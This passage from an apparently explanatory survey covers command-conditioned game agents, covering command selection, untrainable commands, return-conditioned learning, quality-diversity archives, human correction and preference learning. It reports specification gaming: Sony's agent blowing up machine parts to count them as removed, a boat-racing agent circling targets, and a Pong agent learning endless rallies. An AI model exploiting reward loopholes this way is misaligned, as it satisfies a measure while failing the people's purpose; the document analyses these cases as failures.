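| Ancestor's Return + shock | 2,491 | 2,511 | 638 | 888 |
| Sun Scourge + frost | 1,713 | 2,309 | 1,879 | 2,150 |
| Traps + acid | 953 | 2,285 | 1,841 | 2,108 |
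| Skykiller + fire | 1,049 | 2,527 | 1,934 | 2,053 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster + shock | 1,615 | 2,045 | 242 | 888 |

The command for traps with acid counts as a success for traps because the only other entry in their group is melee, although the six weapons together did about 1,470 points of damage, more than the traps did. Skykiller with fire is the only case where the requested weapon came second, behind a bow with fire arrows that did 1,100 points of damage.

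All 16 pairs are compatible. If a user requests two conflicting styles, the agent favours whichever earns more reward, and the user may not know in advance which style that will be.

A program that chooses commands also has to estimate how well untried combinations will work. In MicroRTS, the selector of Leenders and colleagues does this at first by adding up each command's effect on the log-odds of winning, based on that command's separate record. Suppose the executor normally wins half its games, but 60% with GROW and 70% with LIGHT. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, which multiply to 3.5, so the first estimate for the pair is 78%. This estimate ignores whether the two commands help or hinder each other, and results from actual games gradually replace it.

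### Familiar commands against new opponents

Capobianco and colleagues also tested the agent against three machines it had not trained on, and against two strong machines at once. It had trained only on single machines.

| Opponent | Met in training? | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderjaw | Yes | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Specter Prime | Yes | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Stormbird | No | 0.71 | 0.89 |
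| Tremortusk | No | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Dreadwing | No | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Two Thunderjaws | Only singly | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Two Specter Primes | Only singly | 0.74 | 0.33 |

The agent followed its commands about as well against the new machines as against the two familiar ones. The Dreadwing result is the most surprising, because the Dreadwing flies and none of the 19 training machines do.

Against pairs, the agent kept to the requested style but usually lost. The style score mostly measures how the agent does its damage, so an agent can score well in a battle it loses. Two strong machines are harder to beat than one, so the low win rates don't necessarily mean that the agent handled an unfamiliar situation badly. Comparing it with an agent trained against pairs would show how many of the losses were avoidable.

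When the MicroRTS selector faces an unfamiliar opponent, it favours commands that did well against a mixture of known opponents. This is because it estimates the probability of each type of training opponent by counting how often each set of observations occurred with that type, then adding a small constant to every count. With four types and a constant of 1, observations that it has never recorded give each type a probability of 25%. Observations recorded six times with one type and never with the others give that type a probability of 70%.

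### Changing the command in mid-game

Sony's fighting agent took 3.5 steps on average to switch weapons when the command changed mid-battle, although the command never changed during a battle in training. The test covered every switch between the six weapons, and the win rate stayed close to 1.

Capobianco and colleagues kept commands fixed in training because they couldn't know when or why a user would change them. They found that this sped up learning, but the agent learns to act as if the current command will last until the end. For example, a racing agent told to drive at full speed has no reason to save its tyres for a later command.

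Changing weapons is also quick and reversible, whereas a change of strategy may not be. A StarCraft player who has spent everything on buildings for aircraft can't switch to a ground army in a second. A team also risks having its players switch at different times.

In MicroRTS, Leenders and colleagues did train with changing commands, using random schedules that switched them at preset times or in particular game states. To avoid switching too fast, the selector also keeps each combination active for a minimum time and replaces it only with one whose estimated win rate is higher by a set margin.

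### Commands that no agent could carry out

Some commands are impossible to follow from the start because their parts conflict. AlphaStar's statistic z has two parts, the build order and the list of units and buildings. These agree when both come from one recording, but a person might add a Dark Templar to the build order and forget to add it to the list. The agent then cannot follow both parts.

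Other commands become impossible during play. For example, an executor told to produce heavy soldiers can't do so if the enemy destroys its barracks and it lacks the resources to build another.

An agent that cannot carry out a command could keep trying until a deadline, do the nearest possible thing, or return to its normal play. If the command requires a barracks that has been destroyed, rebuilding it is sensible if there is time. A contradictory command should go back to the user before the game starts. In every case the user needs to know what happened, because otherwise an agent that has returned to normal play looks the same as one that ignores its commands.

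The MicroRTS system already records most of what such a report would need, including whether each completed attempt succeeded, failed or timed out. An attempt doesn't automatically count as a success if the executor had no valid chance to show the behaviour. A program could turn these records into messages such as "HEAVY timed out: no barracks since tick 640".

It would be more useful to warn the user earlier. During training, a second network predicts the future obedience reward for each of the four command slots. A builder could train a similar network to predict only the outcome of the current attempt. Since a success earns 12 points and a timeout loses 8, a prediction of −4 would imply

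12p − 8(1 − p) = −4,

so the chance of success, p, is 20% (ignoring outright failures and the smaller rewards for progress). The program could then ask the user whether to continue. This predictor would itself be less reliable in situations unlike those in training.

### Asking for results the agent doesn't control

A command taken from a whole recorded game, like z, partly reflects the opponent's choices, so it can specify something the agent can't achieve. One example is a command to build Battlecruisers, which are large Terran warships that require many resources.

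Suppose 80% of recorded players opened greedily, spending everything on their economy, and 20% opened safely. Half of all opponents attacked early. Greedy players got Battlecruisers only when nobody attacked early. Safe players always got them in that case, and still got them 80% of the time after an early attack. (All these figures are invented.)

| Opening | Share of all games | Chance of Battlecruisers | Share of games with Battlecruisers |
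|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 80% | 50% | 69% |
| Safe | 20% | 90% | 31% |

A network that imitates these players and receives "Battlecruisers" as its command learns the last column. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula:

π(a|s, g) = β(a|s) × P(g|s, a) / P(g|s),

where g is the requested result and β(a|s) is how often the recorded players chose action a. For the greedy opening, this is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.58 = 0.69.

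The agent therefore opens greedily 69% of the time and gets Battlecruisers in 62% of its games. Always opening safely would get them in 90%. Against an opponent who always attacks early, the agent gets them in only 25% of games. More recordings wouldn't help, because the network already imitates the players perfectly.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the same problem with a gambling game. One action always pays 1, and another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When the data come from random play, a third of the games that paid 1 came from the gamble. An agent asked for a payment of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −2.5 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ = −0.17.

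They prove that such an agent can reliably achieve a requested result only if knowing the result wouldn't change the odds of how the game responds to each action. The Battlecruiser command doesn't meet this condition, because half of all greedy openings were attacked early, but none of those that led to Battlecruisers were.

When the command is a total score, Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the agent falls short of it by at most

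ε(1/α + 2)H²,

provided the program lowers the target as the agent scores. Here ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from expected, α is the smallest share of recorded games with the requested score from any starting position, and H is the number of steps, each worth at most 1 point. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and H = 10, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 12 points, which guarantees nothing. If no recorded game reached the requested score, α is 0 and the formula gives no limit at all.

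Reinforcement learning reduces the problem because the agent earns its rewards in games it plays itself. AlphaStar's second stage of training works this way, so a greedy opening that failed to produce Battlecruisers would bring less reward for following z. But training cannot prevent an opponent from attacking before the Battlecruisers are built.

Researchers have also changed what the command means. ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, groups recorded games by how the agent played, regardless of luck, and uses a group's average result as the command. In Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes makes a particular mistake, ESPER's best average result was 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. For ordinary conditioning, the paper reports 0.8 in a table but at most 0.2 in the text. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) also separates the agent's actions from chance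 events.

An average over recorded games can still mislead if the recorded opponents were weak. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the worst result that an opponent could force. In its example, two actions can each score as high as 6, but a good opponent can reduce the first to 0 and the second only to 1. The first action looks better on average against a random opponent, but the method picks the second because its worst result is higher.

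That method can overrate lucky results in games that also involve chance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) gives an example with two actions. One always pays 8, while the other, against the opponent's best reply, pays 5 with a probability of 90% and 15 with a probability of 10%. The second action is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 on average, but the earlier method can choose it because it occasionally pays 15. The paper's version averages over chance before taking the worst case, and it had the best worst-case results across five small games.

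The simplest precaution when designing a statistic like z is to leave out whatever depends heavily on the opponent. For example, the first few items of a build order are a safer command than a list of everything that appeared in the game.

### Checks and fallbacks

A program can check each command before it reaches the policy. The easiest check is whether every setting lies within its trained range, but this does not detect new combinations of settings. For example, if training used two styles one at a time, each with values up to 1, the command (1, 1) passes even though the nearest trained commands, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are each a distance of 1 away. A large distance from the trained commands is only a warning, since Sony's agent handled many untrained pairs of styles well.

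*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) presents a more informative check for robots that learn from demonstrations. The policy treats a new request as a familiar example plus a difference. If a football team had trained with Formation from 0 to 0.6, a request for 0.8 would be 0.6 plus 0.2, and the training data would contain many pairs of settings that are 0.2 apart. A request for 1.5 would need a difference of at least 0.9, which is larger than any in training. The check flags requests like this one before anyone uses the robot.

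Across five simulated tasks, this policy succeeded with 79% of goals outside the training range, compared with about 30% for an ordinary policy and 58% for the best earlier method. On two real tasks, it beat the ordinary policy by 32 percentage points.

The method also assumes that the example and the difference combine in a simple way. This may not hold in football, because attackers can't be offside in their own half. A defence that moves beyond the halfway line loses its offside trap, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 may have a very different effect from going from 0.4 to 0.6.

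When a command fails the check, the program can play without one, as long as training included such play. AlphaStar practised with z at zero, and Sony's agent practised with all its style weights at zero. *TMRL* instead blends play with and without the goal. In its maze, the agent would do best to explore freely at first and follow the goal closely near the end. It needs further training to learn when to do this, so the method can't help in a match already under way. Neither fallback is safe if the situation itself is new, because the agent's normal play is then untested too.

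Trials should therefore change one thing at a time. The manager could first try a new combination against familiar opponents, then a familiar command against new opponents, and then both together. A few good matches are weak evidence that a team can follow a command, because a team that badly mishandles it in one match out of ten would still get through ten trial matches without a failure about 35% of the time, and through 30 matches about 4% of the time.

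## What choosing from a repertoire leaves unspecified

A football team could pass all these tests and still play in a way its manager dislikes. If told to defend deep, it might do so but also foul every forward who comes near the penalty area, because the command sets only the defence's position, and the defenders learned how to tackle in training.

### How much a command can fix

The argument that choosing commands falls short of specifying behaviour has three steps:

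1. A command fixes, at best, the features it names. The task reward, the training data and the practice opponents settle everything else.
2. A choice among N commands conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is 7.6 bits for the 192 command combinations in MicroRTS.
3. Nobody can request behaviour that has no command.

The user controls the features a command names, but the command often changes others too. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in a simulated humanoid that walks under five style weights, including arm swing and step width. As one weight rose from 0.05 to 0.95, the score for that style rose by about 0.41 on average, and the other four scores each shifted by about 0.26. Part of this shift occurs because the weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. When training kept a separate estimate for each style until later in each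 update, the side effects fell to about 0.10, but the humanoid also responded only half as strongly and did much worse at its walking task. In a second simulator, separate estimates again reduced the side effects, with almost no drawback.

The 7.6 bits are an upper limit for the opening choice. If the posture and worker commands change nothing, as the paired tests suggest, only 24 combinations remain, or 4.6 bits. But the selector of Leenders and colleagues can choose again during the game, changing at most one slot each time. That leaves 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 13 options, or 3.7 bits per choice, so ten more choices would bring the total to about 45 bits. AlphaStar, by comparison, has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, or 86 bits, and takes thousands of actions in a game.

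A count of bits is a poor guide to whether a command is good enough, since most instructions that people give one another would look inadequate by this comparison. It matters more whether the agent makes the decisions that the command leaves open as the user would want. A coach who shouts one of 30 calls that the players know conveys at most 4.9 bits, and the players usually do what he wants. Most of AlphaStar's 86 bits concern differences that nobody cares about, such as the exact spot a worker walks to. A manager also wants to leave most decisions to the team.

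Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. The agreement still works because law and custom supply the missing terms, but a learned agent has no such background to fill the gaps in its reward function.

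A human defender told to stay deep knows why teams defend deep and what the manager complained about last week. The trained team has learned only what earned reward against its practice opponents. A short command is enough when the human's knowledge and the team's training would lead to the same play.

A user can't request a behaviour that has no command with any single command, but can sometimes produce it with a sequence of them. For example, a manager with no "counter-attack" command could use a program to order a deep defence while the opponents have the ball, then forward passing for five seconds each time the team wins it back. This requires a team that switches quickly between commands and a command for each part of the plan.

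### An order obeyed and a purpose missed

Sony's fighting agent used the Skykiller's explosive spikes when it was told to remove a machine's parts, such as its canisters. It did this because its reward counted destroyed parts as removed. Capobianco and colleagues call this strategy crude.

The agent obeyed by the usual tests, since it removed more parts when asked to. But a player who wanted a canister in one piece, or wanted the other parts left alone, would be disappointed. The style score doesn't show this, because it measures only the share of the requested parts that the agent removes.

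Wording the request more carefully wouldn't help, because no command distinguishes detached parts from destroyed ones. The player could add a negative weight for the Skykiller and hope that Aloy would shoot the parts off with arrows instead. That might work, but the agent rarely practised with that combination of settings and might find another way to destroy the parts. It would be better to retrain the agent with a reward for detached parts only.

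Loopholes like this also occur without commands. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a boat-racing agent that was rewarded for points and circled the targets instead of finishing the race. Style commands increase the risk because the designers have to get 18 more rewards right.

### What a build order leaves open

AlphaStar's statistic z lists the first 20 buildings and units in a game that lasts about ten minutes. An agent that followed the list perfectly would still have to decide:

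- when to attack, and when to retreat from a fight that is going badly;
- where to attack, for instance at the main base or at a newer one with fewer defenders;
- what to sacrifice, such as a base given up to save the army, or workers lost in holding off an early attack;
- where to put buildings, which can block an entrance or leave it open;
- whether to scout, when, and with which unit;
- what to make after the 20th item;
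- when to abandon the plan because the opponent has found an answer to it.

Several of these decisions matter as much as the build order. In AlphaStar, the reward for winning and the penalty for departing from human play shape these decisions. Two agents with the same z could decide differently if they had practised against different opponents, and the person who chose z would have no control over the difference.

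### Where a repertoire gets its limits

Designers list only the styles they foresee, and recorded games contain only what people have done. Training for wins then weakens strategies that lose at first, including some that would have become good with more practice. Users can see the designers' limits by reading the menu, but the limits from recorded games and training are harder to see because the menu still lists commands that the agent has stopped following.

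Quality-diversity algorithms protect strategies that lose at first. They build an archive of policies that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. *MAP-Elites* is a simple version, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains. For a football team it could work as follows:

1. Divide play by two features, such as ten levels of defensive height and ten levels of passing, to make a grid of 100 cells.
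2. Create some random policies, play matches with each, and store each one in the cell that fits its play.
3. Pick a stored policy at random, alter its network slightly, and play matches with the altered copy.
4. Put the copy in the cell that fits its play. If another policy is already there, keep whichever wins more.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

A policy that stays deep and rarely passes competes only with policies of the same kind. If it wins 20% of its matches and the policy currently in its grid cell wins 15%, it replaces that policy, even if policies in other cells win 70%.

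A manager choosing from the finished archive picks one of at most 100 stored teams. That choice conveys no more than 6.6 bits, and the manager has to accept the rest of the team's behavior. The manager's options are also still limited by the features that define the archive, which *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) notes are normally chosen by expert users. In this grid, a team that attacks down the left and one that attacks down the right can land in the same cell, and the algorithm then discards one of them.

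A strategy-conditioned policy is closely related to such an archive. The first layer of a simple network computes

W_s s + W_c c + b,

where the W's and b are learned numbers. If c never changes, W_c c + b is a constant, and what remains is an ordinary policy that depends only on the situation. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes a method that uses this fact to turn a conditioned policy into archive entries. A conditioned policy therefore works like an archive with one entry for every possible command. It needs one network, whereas Justesen and colleagues note that archives typically hold hundreds or thousands.

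A program can also select the policy. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) builds an archive of policies in advance, and the agent draws on it to recover when its current policy makes poor progress. This works only if the archive contains a policy that suits the problem.

### Selecting among scripts

Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018), in *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, studied selection without a learned executor. Their program plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II, and has 25 hand-written, rule-based build orders. These cover more than z does, since each one sets which units to make, when to add bases, and whether to attack.

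Every five seconds of game time, a network estimates the chance of winning with each build order. The program switches if another build order's estimate is at least 0.01 higher, though normally not in the first six minutes. The network learned first from 2.8 million games with random switches and then from games in which it made most of the choices. The ranges below cover four versions of the network.

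| Opponents | Win rate without switching | Win rate with the selector |
|---|---|---|
| Those used in training | 79.3% | 87.8–88.8% |
| A new version of Locutus | 38.7% | 57.9–63.5% |
| A new version of McRave | 55.6% | 69.3–72.5% |

The test started games with each available build order in turn, so the middle column includes many games with an unsuitable plan. The selector could recover in those games by switching to another build order. In MicroRTS, the selector showed no measurable gain over a good fixed command for each opponent. Gehring and colleagues don't make this comparison, so their gains may come largely from switching away from bad openings.

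The selector can only choose among the 25 existing build orders. If all 25 lose to some opponent, it can only find the one that loses least often. But anyone who wants to know when the program will attack can read the rules. Choosing a script specifies as little as choosing a learned strategy does, but a person has already specified the rest in the script.

### Finer, combined and negative commands

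A menu can be much larger than 192 combinations. If a manager sets the football team's eight continuous parameters in steps of 0.05, each has 21 values, and with the two switches a choice from the menu carries about 37 bits. The extra bits let the manager specify passing or spacing more finely, but not which side to attack on. Combining styles also adds variety, and Sony's agent did well with many pairs it hadn't been trained on, but the combinations still draw on the same set of styles.

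Behavioural foundation models offer more freedom, because the user can write a new reward after training. These are policies trained without any particular task. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that they approximate every reward as

r(s) ≈ φ(s)ᵀc,

where φ(s) is a list of learned features of the situation. A program finds the c that best fits the requested reward, and c then serves as the command. If the features can reproduce the reward exactly, the resulting policy is, in theory, the best one for it.

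Suppose the features cover passing and defensive depth, and a manager asks for a reward made up equally of passing and attacking down the left. If the side of an attack is unrelated to both features, the best fit keeps only the passing part, and the team plays as if the manager had asked for nothing else. A program could at least warn the manager that the fit had lost half the variation in the requested reward. The training data also impose a limit. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models of this type tend to collapse to a few policies when the data cover too little.

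A negative command rules out one thing and leaves the rest open. If an agent uses six weapons equally often, telling it which one to use conveys 2.6 bits, while telling it which one to avoid conveys only 0.26. But if it would choose the forbidden weapon three-quarters of the time, the ban conveys 2 bits. Negative commands are therefore most useful against a habit. Sony's agent favours the Skykiller by default, and it followed a command that discouraged this weapon. But the command is a penalty, so the agent may still use the weapon when it expects to gain enough from it. Users can also forbid only what is on the menu, which doesn't include "don't destroy the parts".

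### Words and new training

Language lets a user say almost anything, including conditions and exceptions, but a system may not be able to act on all of it. The football interpreter turns "attack down the right" into ten numbers, none of which represents a side of the pitch. The MiniRTS executor receives the user's words, but it can act only on what it learned from its recordings.

A language model might supply some of the unstated terms, since its training text contains a lot about what people usually mean. But *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) cautions that language models have incomplete objectives too.

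Designers can add a missing command by training the agent further. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reduces the work of writing the reward function. A language model writes several reward functions from a text description, and the system trains an agent with each of the most promising ones. A second model, which can interpret video, compares the agents in pairs. A person then comments on the best agent, and the next round begins. This can produce driving that no existing setting offers, but each round requires new training runs, so the method is practical for a game studio but too slow for a manager at half-time.

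### A person who watches and corrects

A manager doesn't have to foresee every fault if somebody can watch the team and correct it. Most human supervision works this way. Such correction makes short commands much safer, but it depends on three conditions.

The error has to be visible. An exploding canister is obvious, but a spectator may not notice that a defender has stopped marking his opponent until the opponent scores.

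The person also needs time to act. AlphaStar may take up to 22 actions in five seconds, so if the person needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and change the command, it may take up to 44 actions before the change.

Finally, a new command can correct only reversible harm. A team that passes too little in one attack can pass more in the next, but a new command doesn't take back a goal or restore a lost army. This matters less in games, because the players can start another match.

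Even when all three conditions hold, the person still needs a command that would correct the fault or a way to take over the controls. Someone who sees Aloy blowing up parts can stop her but can't use the existing commands to show her how to detach them.

Corrections can also be used for training. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's interventions on a robot as evidence of their preferences and uses them to guide further learning. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts ratings that people give during play into comparisons and learns a reward from them, so training can continue after the people have left.

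### Learning a reward from comparisons

Comparisons let people ask for behaviour that they can recognise but can't describe in a formula or demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network r̂ learned to predict the answers by assuming that

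P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If these are 2 and 1, the predicted chance of preferring clip 1 is 73%. The agent meanwhile trained on r̂ as its reward, and people compared clips of its latest attempts.

In this way, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Nobody wrote a reward for backflips, and the robot had no list of tricks to choose from. If the person always picks one of the two clips, 900 comparisons convey up to 900 bits, far more than one choice from the MicroRTS menu.

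| | Choosing a command | Learning a reward from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| When the person acts | During play | During training |
| What the person can ask for | What the menu covers | Whatever the person can recognise in a clip |
| To change the request | Send another command | Make more comparisons and train again |

A learned reward can also fail to serve its purpose. In some Pong runs, a program with access to the true score supplied all the comparisons early in training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues conclude that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. Their clips would also be too short to show a counter-attack, which includes a long wait before the break. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per second of video.

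### Letting people name the commands

Some methods use human judgements to decide what the repertoire should contain. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) and *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) learn the features of a quality-diversity archive from people's answers instead of having an expert choose them. The second paper reports results that compare well with those from hand-made features.

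Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, combine preference learning with commands at run time. People compare two recordings of a robot and name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness. For a task that involved moving toast to a plate, they made 295 comparisons of recordings and used 41 different labels. One network learns to score a recording on any criterion from its description. The policy then learns to imitate each recording given its scores on a chosen set of criteria:

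−log π(a | s, l₁, r₁, …, l_K, r_K),

where l₁ to l_K are the descriptions and r₁ to r_K the scores. At run time, the user sets the scores to aim for.

In one simulated task, a robot had to put a nut on one of two pegs. The first recordings included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. Given target scores for the right peg and high speed, a combination nobody had demonstrated, the trained policy was faster than any recorded placement on that peg. Its throughput was 1.19, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. With different target scores, the same policy put the nut on the left peg with a throughput of 1.24.

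People also changed their criteria as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether it made each fold at all, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment. Few designers would have specified both sets of criteria in advance.

The user still has to choose sensible target scores, and Torne and colleagues acknowledge that each trained policy accepts only a fixed set of criteria. If a user thinks of a new criterion while the robot is working, people have to compare recordings by that criterion and retrain the policy before the user can give it as a command.
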